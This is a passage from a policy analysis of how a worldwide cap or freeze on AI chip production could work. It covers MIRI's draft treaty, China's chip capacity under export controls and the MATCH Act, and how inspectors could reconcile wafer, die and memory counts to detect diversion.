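A research ban would avoid that build-up, but it would take effect slowly. *Slowing Moore's Law* predicted that progress would die out quickly if research stopped. But TSMC already has several years of improvements in development, so governments would have to block production of those as well. According to TrendForce, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production.

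Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research on better ways to make AI-relevant chips and their components, and on designs for faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical body would classify each type of restricted work as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled work. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or provide controlled tools for it.

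These rules would partly make up for a weakness in the draft's optional production limit, which counts chips rather than their computing power. But Article VIII is about research, so it isn't clear whether it would stop TSMC from starting production on a process it had already developed.

MIRI's main reasons for freezing chip technology are that new manufacturing methods might allow someone to make AI chips outside the few known factories, and that more efficient chips would be easier to hide. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 110 megawatts, at about 1.1 kilowatts each. If efficiency improved by 40% a year for ten years, an equally powerful cluster would need less than 4 megawatts, as much as many industrial buildings use.

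*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deals mainly with algorithms and leaves open whether governments should restrict chip research. Two of its 28 proposed mechanisms, monitoring fabs and monitoring chip design software, would apply to hardware. The software comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and designers also need a kit of specifications from the fab that will make the chip. The software companies and fabs could refuse to supply anyone working on a prohibited design.

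Research on new manufacturing processes would probably be easier to police than research on AI algorithms. According to the paper, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two recent models required fewer than eight H100s to develop, and there is no known reliable way to find every cluster of that size. By contrast, testing a new transistor process requires a working fab or a specialised laboratory, and developing it for mass production costs billions of dollars.

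Chip design is harder to control, because a small team with copied software can do much of the work before it makes anything. Approved AI models might also help the team. But it would eventually need a fab to make the chips in large numbers.

The paper guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would reduce it to 1–10% of its former level. It calls this figure speculative and gives no equivalent for hardware. Chip research might fall even further, since most of it happens at large companies that would be unlikely to break the law openly. The harder problem may be deciding what to ban. TSMC's work on A14 will improve phone processors as well as AI chips, so MIRI's article, read strictly, would stop improvements to both.

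### What a freeze would cost

Phone owners would lose relatively little in the first few years of a freeze on nodes. They would miss out on either the 10–15% speed increase that TSMC expects from its A14 node or the longer battery life that manufacturers could offer by running the chip at the same speed with less power. Cheap phones seldom use the newest node, so their buyers would notice the freeze later.

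If chip technology were frozen, AI users would pay more for electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre can run about 0.9 million H100-equivalents today. If energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, a data centre with the same power supply could run 2.5 million after three years. Governments could let companies redesign chips to do the same computing with less power, but this would also make secret clusters harder to detect.

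The harm to science depends on what governments freeze. Many climate and physics simulations use 64-bit arithmetic, which designers of AI chips have increasingly neglected. According to Nvidia's specifications, Blackwell Ultra performs a little over 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with about 5 trillion for the older P100. Researchers who run such simulations would lose little from a ban on new tensor cores and low-precision number formats. A node freeze would hurt them more, because it would also stop improvements in the ordinary processors they use.

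### Where the engineering would go

Engineers who could no longer shrink transistors would look for other ways to improve chips, and would probably find some. For example, the speed Taalas claims for its HC1 chip comes from building the model into the circuit, and the chip is made on a process several generations old. A node freeze would encourage inventions like this, which a freeze on AI chip designs would cover.

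Buyers could also get more for their money without any new technology. Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the difference is because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. If Nvidia cut its prices during a freeze, customers could afford more chips of the same quality. A cap on total computing power would prevent lower prices from increasing the stock of computing power faster than governments intended.

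New materials and stacked transistors could get around poorly written rules. For example, a ban on features below a certain size would not cover a chip that fits in more transistors by stacking them. Regulators could instead limit the computing power of each chip, whatever its structure, and lower the limit if developers found a way to do more with the same rated speed.

Some engineers might also take their knowledge to countries outside the agreement, but they would still need a fab and suppliers willing to equip it. China has the best chance of continuing alone, since it has experienced chip companies and already makes AI processors without EUV machines.

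## Could China's chip industry be brought under the same cap?

A worldwide cap on AI chips would need China's consent. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers can refuse to supply China, but they can't stop Chinese factories from using the machines they already own. China makes only about 3% of the world's new AI computing power, so other countries could probably cap their own output for at least four years before China's stock caught up. A single record-sized training run takes far fewer chips than catching up would, and China may already have enough for one.

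### What China makes today

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and, in 4-bit arithmetic, a seventh of the B300's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and 2.5% of the 35 million H100-equivalents projected for the world. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at 80%, so China's total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of world output.

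Much of this output depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American controls of December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards. The table uses median estimates from Epoch AI, which describes them as uncertain, especially those for smuggling.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
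| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of world output. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026.

Half of Huawei's chips contain no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a worldwide cap on HBM would not limit them. A rule that allowed only inference chips would also be hard to apply, because the 950PR, which Huawei sells for reading prompts, uses the same processor dies as the 950DT, which has faster memory. Inspectors would have to check which memory Huawei attached to each die, or the rule would have to limit the dies themselves.

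Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, although Huawei admits that supply can't keep up with demand. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei will almost certainly not catch up with Nvidia by 2030. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind, because Nvidia keeps improving too.

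### Processors without EUV

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes the Ascend 950 on its N+3 process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes N+3 as a 7nm-class process that doesn't use EUV. SMIC instead prints the finest layers with DUV machines in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. The extra steps take time and cause more defects. The process fits 113 million transistors in each square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

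The Economist, in a December 2026 article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that only about 40% of the chips SMIC makes this way work, compared with the usual 80%. It cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Only some of these machines make advanced chips. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, as Chinese companies bought machines while they still could.

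A rough calculation suggests that SMIC has enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a wafer holds about 143 such dies. If 40% of the dies work and a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, each wafer yields 23 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s planned for 2026 would need about 47,000 wafers. SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The AI chips would take less than two months of that output, which supports Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit. But phone processors are made on the same production lines, and real yields for dies this large may be lower than assumed here.

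Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, disagrees. He told investors that the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028 is production capacity, above all for advanced wafers, and that it should ease considerably in about five years. Chinese manufacturers reportedly plan to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. That would be nearly three times TSMC's current 3nm capacity, so the target looks very ambitious for companies that still depend on imported lithography machines.

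### Memory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together already have capacity for at least 400,000 a month. CXMT also gets fewer working stacks from each wafer, and its technology is about two generations behind.

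The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM need four stacks each, or about a million in total. That is less than 2% of the stacks UBS expects the world to need in 2026. Even this estimate may be too high, since Tom's Hardware found in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied entirely on Chinese HBM, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario, China increases its HBM wafer capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. A worldwide cap would have to hold production to roughly 9 million a year to keep the stock from growing in the long run, so Huawei alone would exceed it. China's share is small enough to matter little to a three-year cap on the world's stock,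 but a ten-year cap would depend on including China.

### Chinese tools and the work on EUV

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein cited in The Economist. But a fab needs many kinds of machine, and lithography remains a weak point. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says China has no domestic substitute for ASML's immersion DUV machines in volume production. No fab has been confirmed to be using the most advanced scanner from the Chinese company SMEE.

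China's work on EUV is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The analysts in the Wall Street Journal report think China will need at least ten years to match today's machines, with one estimate as long as 50 years. A ten-year pause would thus end at about the time China might first have its own EUV machines.

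Huawei also plans to fit in more transistors by stacking two or more layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Hybrid bonding, the method meant for taller HBM stacks, joins the layers, and most of the bonding equipment is outside American export controls. Huawei says its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area than the previous one. It won't use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, because large dies are much harder to stack. Epoch AI calculates that a fault rate that left half of two-layer phone chips working would leave only about 1% of stacks made from the largest AI dies working.

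A cap on accelerators would allow Huawei to keep improving LogicFolding on phone chips throughout a pause and then apply it to AI chips when the pause ended.

### The MATCH Act

The United States is trying to limit Chinese chipmaking without China's agreement. The MATCH Act would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. It would also place tighter restrictions on SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC and all their subsidiaries.

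The bill was close to becoming law as of early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Two related bills would also be attached. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require advanced chips sold abroad to have some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring.

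Negotiators have softened the part about maintenance. ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines at the named companies, rather than being barred from doing so. Chinese fabs can keep their present machines running much longer with the manufacturer's help, and American officials could allow or block that help as relations changed.

Bernstein's analysts thought the April version of the bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level and make existing equipment almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. If so, it would have worked as a production cap imposed from outside. The softened version is less likely to have that effect.

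The Economist argues that the bill would hurt Western companies and do little to slow China. Chinese buyers would turn to local toolmakers, who would gain the revenue and experience they need to improve, while ASML would lose money it now spends on research. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese lithography company could hire its local engineers and take the machines apart. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28nm chips, so buyers of cars and electronics would also face a shortage.

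The growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2021 fits this argument, but it doesn't prove that export controls caused the growth, since the Chinese government was subsidising these companies anyway. Their larger market share also doesn't show that they can replace ASML. The controls have clearly held back Huawei's output so far. Their drawback will come later, if China builds a supply chain that no outside government can interrupt.

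Whether to tighten controls or seek China's consent depends on how long the pause is meant to last. If China refused to join a pause of three or four years, tighter controls would help, because China could hardly replace the machines in that time. In a ten-year pause, China's self-sufficiency would matter more, and its consent would be more useful than another round of controls. The MATCH Act could make that consent harder to get. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the act would write existing controls into law, so no future president could lift them alone. An American negotiator would then have to persuade Congress before offering China relief from the controls.

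### If China joined the agreement

China would enter a pause far behind in AI computing power. Bernstein estimates that it had 14% as much as the United States in 2025, which works out to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, gives a lower figure of 1.16 million for Chinese companies. Google alone had about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Adding China's domestic production in 2026 to the higher estimate gives about 3 million at the end of 2026, compared with 52 million in the rest of the world.

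How governments divided a cap would determine whether this gap grew or shrank. The table shows the stocks after three years, in millions of H100-equivalents, if no chips wear out. The third row assumes that China makes as much as its memory supply allows, about 7 million over the three years.

| Rule | China | Rest of the world | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes AI chips | 3 | 52 | 17 to 1 |
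| Everyone halves 2026 output | 4.7 | 103 | 22 to 1 |
| Each side may make 4.5 million a year, and China uses only its own chips | 10 | 66 | 7 to 1 |
| Each side may add 4.5 million a year, and China buys what it can't make | 17 | 66 | 4 to 1 |

An equal percentage cut would widen the gap, because it would preserve each side's share of current production, and China's share of production is even smaller than its share of the stock. China would therefore have little reason to sign. Equal yearly totals would be much more attractive to China. They would cut output in the rest of the world by 87% but barely restrict China before 2030, since it couldn't make the permitted 4.5 million H100-equivalents a year until about 2029. American negotiators would presumably object that only one side was giving anything up.

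Giving China and the rest of the world equal stocks would be even harder. The rest of the world would have to destroy 49 million H100-equivalents or let China add that many, and the second option would nearly double the world's stock during a pause meant to contain it.

A hardware freeze raises the same problem for quality. If each country had to stay at its present level, Huawei's chips would remain at a seventh of the B300's speed while the agreement lasted. A common ceiling would be easier for China to accept. If no one could make a chip faster than the B300, Nvidia would have to stop making its chips faster at once, while Huawei could keep improving until it reached that speed. Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's slightly older B200 is due in late 2028.

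China would probably want something in return for accepting either rule. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), which suggests it might ask for relief from controls on memory, lithography and maintenance. But that relief would increase China's capacity to make AI chips if the agreement failed, so other governments might instead offer finished chips, under the monitoring that MIRI's draft treaty proposes.

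Finished chips may not appeal much to China. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. According to the Wall Street Journal, senior officials in Beijing found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Shilov (2026) reports in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* that China has even considered barring its companies from using foreign chip factories. A government trying to reduce its dependence on American technology would worry that the United States could cut off imported chips again. It would more likely ask for the same chip total as the United States and the right to fill its share from its own factories.

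Inspectors would then need access to those factories. Huawei is adding two fabs of its own, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Tom's Hardware reports that their ownership is unclear. A Chinese quota would do little to limit production unless the government declared every such plant.

### If China stayed outside

If every other country stopped making AI chips at the start of 2027 and China kept going, China would start with 3 million H100-equivalents and need 52 million to match the rest of the world.

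The table scales up Epoch AI's figures for Huawei to cover all Chinese designers, assuming Huawei gets 65% of Chinese HBM. This gives a national output of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.5 million in 2028. Output rises steeply until 2030 and stays level afterwards. Epoch AI considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM capacity by 2030 reasonable and an 18-fold increase for the whole country optimistic. The last column applies the six-year chip life used earlier.

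| China's HBM capacity | Chinese output in 2030 | Years to match, if no chips wear out | Years to match, if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at the 2026 level | 1.1 million | 45 | 5.8 |
| Grows 10-fold by 2030 | 13 million | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Grows 18-fold by 2030 | 23 million | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The times in the last column are shorter mainly because the frozen stock would wear out without being replaced. In the first row, China's stock hardly grows, and China pulls ahead only because everyone else's chips have failed. In practice, owners would repair their chips, so the decline would be slower. Still, if China stayed outside the cap, other countries would be safer with a cap that let them replace old chips than with a complete halt.

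China might also be slower than the table suggests, because a halt elsewhere would leave it with no new foreign HBM to smuggle and no new Nvidia chips to buy. But it could also be faster, because Huawei could avoid the HBM limit by fitting more of its chips with ordinary memory, as it does with the 950PR. If China met its target of 500,000 advanced wafers a month and used a tenth of them for chips like the Ascend 950, it could make about 7 million H100-equivalents a year.

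Other governments would be unlikely to wait until China caught up. They could write the agreement to raise their cap when China's stock reached a set fraction of theirs. To keep a tenfold lead with 52 million H100-equivalents, they would have to start adding chips when China passed 5.2 million, near the end of 2028 in either growth scenario. If they accepted a fivefold lead, they could wait until about the end of 2029.

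The time needed to match the whole stock is also the wrong measure of danger from a single training run, which needs far fewer chips. If GPT-6 Astra used 250,000 H100-equivalents, a Chinese laboratory would have to gather about a twelfth of the chips already in the country, and get them to work together, to repeat the run.

Training a frontier model on Chinese chips is difficult but probably won't remain so for long. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has improved since, and DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, although running a model is easier than training one. Huawei also plans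 to link 8,192 chips in one system by the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later. Links between distant chips in such a system will be slower than links between neighbours, so its actual training speed is uncertain.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department took a first step toward blocking their access to clusters that could train advanced models. A cap on chip production alone would not stop them from renting chips that already exist.

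### Would China accept restraint?

Calls for a slowdown in September 2026 did not produce a common position. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed pacing frontier model development but conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to stay ahead of China. That same weekend, President Xi Jinping used a BRICS summit in New Delhi to promote a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

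Xi's proposal concerns the spread of AI and doesn't show whether he would accept a limit on training. If China mainly wants other countries to use its models, it could accept a pause, because existing models would keep running. But a pause would keep Chinese open models behind the best American ones.

China has a stronger reason to accept a cap because its disadvantage in chips is growing quickly in absolute terms. Nvidia alone is expected to make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, while Huawei might make one million in 2028 with Chinese memory. A halt at the start of 2027 would leave China about 50 million H100-equivalents behind. If the halt came two years later, the gap would probably be several times as large. If Chinese leaders believe computing power will decide who leads in AI, they should prefer an early cap to a late one, even if it leaves them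 behind.

Sceptics can answer that China would sign for this reason and then use the time to catch up. The bottleneck Liang describes would ease during a five-year pause, and Huawei would have its first folded AI chip ready to manufacture in 2030. A cap that covered only accelerators would still allow Chinese companies to build fabs for phone and car chips, train engineers and develop lithography machines. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be able to make far more AI chips than it could at the start.

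Both accounts of China's motives are plausible, and under either one China would be most willing to accept a cap on accelerators that left the rest of its chip industry free to grow. The United States could reduce the risk by insisting on limits on chipmaking equipment and stacking technology too. But China would then lose the part of the bargain it valued most, and might decide it was better off outside the agreement.

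## How would a cap be monitored and enforced?

Inspectors could monitor a cap by counting goods at each stage of chip production and comparing the totals. A company that hid accelerators at one stage would leave wafers, dies or memory unaccounted for at another. Large violations would be fairly easy to find this way. But the chips for one record-sized training run amount to less than 1% of the world's yearly output, so the counts would have to be very accurate.

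### What inspectors would count

EUV machines are the easiest items to count, because ASML installs every one and its engineers return to service them. Its records of installations, visits and spare parts would show whether a company was equipping an undeclared fab. The records would be of little use for estimating how many AI chips a declared fab was making, because making them takes so few machines. If each wafer needs about 14 EUV exposures and a machine completes 2,000 exposures a day, three or four machines, roughly 1% of those in service, could print all the processor dies for a cap of 9 million H100-equivalents a year.

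Inspectors would therefore also need counts from inside the plants. At a fab, they would record how many wafers the company started for each design and how many dies passed testing. They would compare these figures with the HBM stacks that memory makers shipped and the packages that packaging plants completed. At each site, the calculation is the same:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received or made} - \text{shipped} - \text{destroyed} - \text{closing stock}$$

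The table shows a hypothetical month under the cap of 9 million. The fab makes dies for an accelerator like Nvidia's B300, which uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks. A wafer holds 64 such dies, 70% of them work, and 5% of the accelerators fail after packaging. In the last column, the fab tells inspectors that only 63% of its dies work and secretly sends the working dies it hid to be packaged elsewhere.

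| Count | Honest month | Month with hidden dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 896,000 | 896,000 |
| Dies declared working | 627,200 | 564,480 |
| HBM stacks shipped by memory makers | 2,508,800 | 2,508,800 |
| HBM stacks needed for the declared dies | 2,508,800 | 2,257,920 |
| Accelerators declared complete | 297,920 | 268,128 |
| HBM stacks unaccounted for | 0 | 250,880 |

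A yield of 63% is believable, so an inspector who saw only the fab's figures might notice nothing wrong. But the missing memory is enough for 31,360 accelerators. To hide that too, the fab would need false records from a memory maker, which is usually in another country.

Inspectors could also check the faulty dies. The fab in the example declares 331,520 of them, but 62,720 of those work. If the fab had removed the working dies, the pile of rejects would be smaller than declared. If it had left them there to collect later, a random retest of 20 rejects would have a 98% chance of finding at least one working die. In practice, some rejects partly work, which makes retests less clear-cut, but inspectors could ask to see every reject counted and crushed.

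Small errors in the declared yield add up. The hidden dies would be enough for about 30,000 working accelerators a month, or 100,000 in less than four months.

Exporters already report some of the chip sales that regulators would need to track under a cap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes monthly reports that companies must send the US government when they ship advanced chips without a licence to American-owned businesses in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The reports list each product's name, computing power, quantity and destination, along with the buyer and its ultimate parent company. A cap would need similar reports from every producer on all sales, and inspectors to verify them.

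### Telling an accelerator from a phone or graphics chip

An inspector could easily distinguish today's accelerators from phone processors. Graphics cards are harder to separate, as the table shows.

| | Phone processor | Gaming graphics card | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | About 120 mm² | Up to about 750 mm² | About 1,600 mm² in a B300 |
| Memory | Mobile memory | Graphics memory on separate chips | HBM beside the processor |
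| Advanced packaging such as CoWoS | No | No | Yes |
| Fast links to other processors | No | No | Yes |
| Other circuits | Camera and display | Display and 3D graphics | Few |

No single feature reliably identifies the chips a cap should cover. Apple's A17 Pro phone chip has 19 billion transistors and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so a limit of 30 billion would separate them. But that limit would also catch Apple's M3 Max laptop processor and Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which each have about 92 billion. A rule covering only chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would exempt both of those products, but it would also exempt AI accelerators without HBM, such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

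Any fixed limit also gives designers a reason to stay just below it, and US export controls have produced several examples. The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high computing speed with links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which matched the A100's computing speed but reduced its link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, the government removed link speed from the criteria. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the government added a limit on performance density, or computing speed relative to chip area, so that buyers couldn't get the same power by combining many smaller chips.

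Nvidia designed new products around those limits too. On the government's scale, the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, above the main limit of 4,800, and the version for China scored about 4,700. The H20 scored 2,368, just under a second limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. These products were legal, and each time the government had to decide whether to change the rule.

Officials seem to have expected this. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the 2023 rules included a "gray zone" of chips that fell below the limits but that companies still had to report before exporting.

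A production cap could reduce the incentive to design chips just below a threshold by counting every chip above a low minimum against the quota, in proportion to its computing power. If an H100 counted as one unit, an H20 would count as about 0.15. If the cap instead covered only chips above a high threshold, the H20 might not count at all, and a company could make as many as it liked. Proportional counting would also cover graphics cards and some laptop chips, which would mean more paperwork for companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

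Regulators also need to know a chip's true speed. Since January 2026, the US has required independent laboratories in the country to test the performance of H200-class chips before companies export them to China. The requirement is in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. Inspectors enforcing a cap could send random samples of chips to similar laboratories.

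### The November 2026 rule on chip factories

Testing finished chips comes too late if a factory has already made them for a customer that lied about their purpose. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC traced the design to another Chinese customer and stopped supplying that customer.

The US responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. According to a later notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), they could do so in three ways, which relied on the government's approval of the designer, its approval of the packaging company,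 or criteria that identified certain designers as trustworthy. A packaging company could, for example, confirm that a finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed two of these options for designers from China and a long list of other countries. Morales (2026) explains in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that factories can no longer judge a design's performance from the customer's specifications. The presumption covers processors made at the 16- or 14-nanometre node or below that meet certain transistor counts. These designers can no longer overcome it with a low transistor count or the absence of HBM, and generally need government approval themselves.

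The licence requirement applies to shipments anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that factories need a licence whenever the designer of such a chip is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a group of allied countries can't become authorized, so Israeli companies without prior approval face immediate disruption.

TSMC changed its practice within days. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), the company will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Most Chinese designers will have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

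The rule is the closest existing model for checks at the factory, because it makes the manufacturer responsible for knowing what it is making and extends that duty to packaging. It also shows the drawback of a broad presumption, since TSMC reportedly held back shipments for non-Chinese designers too. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports a source's warning that the rule affects phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. TSMC has not confirmed that it held back shipments.

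Like other export controls, the rule doesn't limit how many chips TSMC may make for approved designers such as Nvidia. It also relies on TSMC to screen its own customers, with no inspectors in the fab. TSMC has good reason to screen Chinese customers carefully, since a mistake could bring a large penalty and those customers provide a small part of its revenue. Under a cap, it would have less reason to report that its largest customer had exceeded a quota.

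### How much cheating would matter?

Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, probably equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. The table compares that figure with the 35 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026 and with a cap of 9 million a year.

| Secret training run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 2026 output | Share of output under the cap |
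|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as GPT-6 Astra, in five months | 250,000 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Same size, spread over a year | 104,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Ten times as large, in five months | 2,500,000 | 7.1% | 28% |
| Ten times as large, after three years of better training methods | 93,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A cap makes diversion easier to detect, because the same number of missing chips is a larger share of a smaller total. But a cheater could still match GPT-6 Astra's cluster by diverting 0.28% of each year's output over ten years under the cap.

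Repeating GPT-6 Astra's training run would not advance the frontier, since the model already exists. The third row is therefore closer to the violation a pause is meant to prevent, and nobody could hide a quarter of the world's permitted output. Fithian told Nautilus that the scale of a worrying violation makes the answer "very favorable", but added that the verification tools still need development.

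The last row is less reassuring. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The row uses a factor of 3, but progress could be even slower during a pause.

Chips already sold may be a bigger problem than production. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, and are enough for 13 clusters the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A cheater might find it easier to buy some of these than to falsify records at both a fab and a memory maker.

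Inspectors would have to follow each accelerator until someone installed it in a declared data centre, as MIRI's draft treaty requires, because chips can be smuggled after they leave the factory. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia GPUs reached China by the end of 2025 despite export controls, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). Even the lower figure is almost three times the number of chips Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's manufacturers made these chips openly, and they disappeared from view only after leaving the factory, so perfect counts at TSMC would not have prevented the smuggling.

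### Hidden factories and new producers

Nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that this will remain true in the coming years. A hidden factory might become feasible if training comes to need fewer or simpler chips. The paper argues that governments would by then have a worse problem, because a data centre with enough chips to break the agreement would be smaller than the factory and harder to find.

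A hidden factory wouldn't need much capacity. At the yields in the ledger, 100,000 accelerators require about 4,700 wafers, or fewer than 400 a month for a year. The main obstacles would be getting a modern process to work and obtaining the machines and HBM unnoticed. Chinese factories run modern processes without EUV, but they do so openly and with hundreds of imported machines.

An undeclared production line inside a known factory seems a more realistic danger than a secret factory. It could use existing machines and trained staff, and its deliveries might not stand out among the trucks that already come and go. Inspectors would need access to the whole site, including the parts that make phone chips.

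If governments stopped trusting the counts, they could halt production. Inspectors would then only need to confirm that no wafers were moving. The threat of a halt would also give companies a strong reason to keep accurate records. Governments might hesitate to order a halt, though, if phone and car makers depended on the same plant.

Monitoring and enforcing a cap becomes harder as more companies learn to make AI chips. *The Closing Window* lists the inability to track new production as one way governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and rates it difficult to reverse. According to the paper, a manufacturing method that doesn't need a giant factory is unlikely in the near term, because new methods have historically taken decades to mature. Ordinary competition is a nearer risk. Huawei is adding its own fabs, Intel and Samsung want TSMC's customers, and several governments subsidise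 domestic chipmaking to avoid depending on Taiwan. A government that wants to keep a future cap feasible has a reason to limit this spread, but its industrial policy may encourage it.

### Staff and intrusion compared with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In recent years it has covered about 1,300 facilities and other sites with around 300 inspectors and a safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year.

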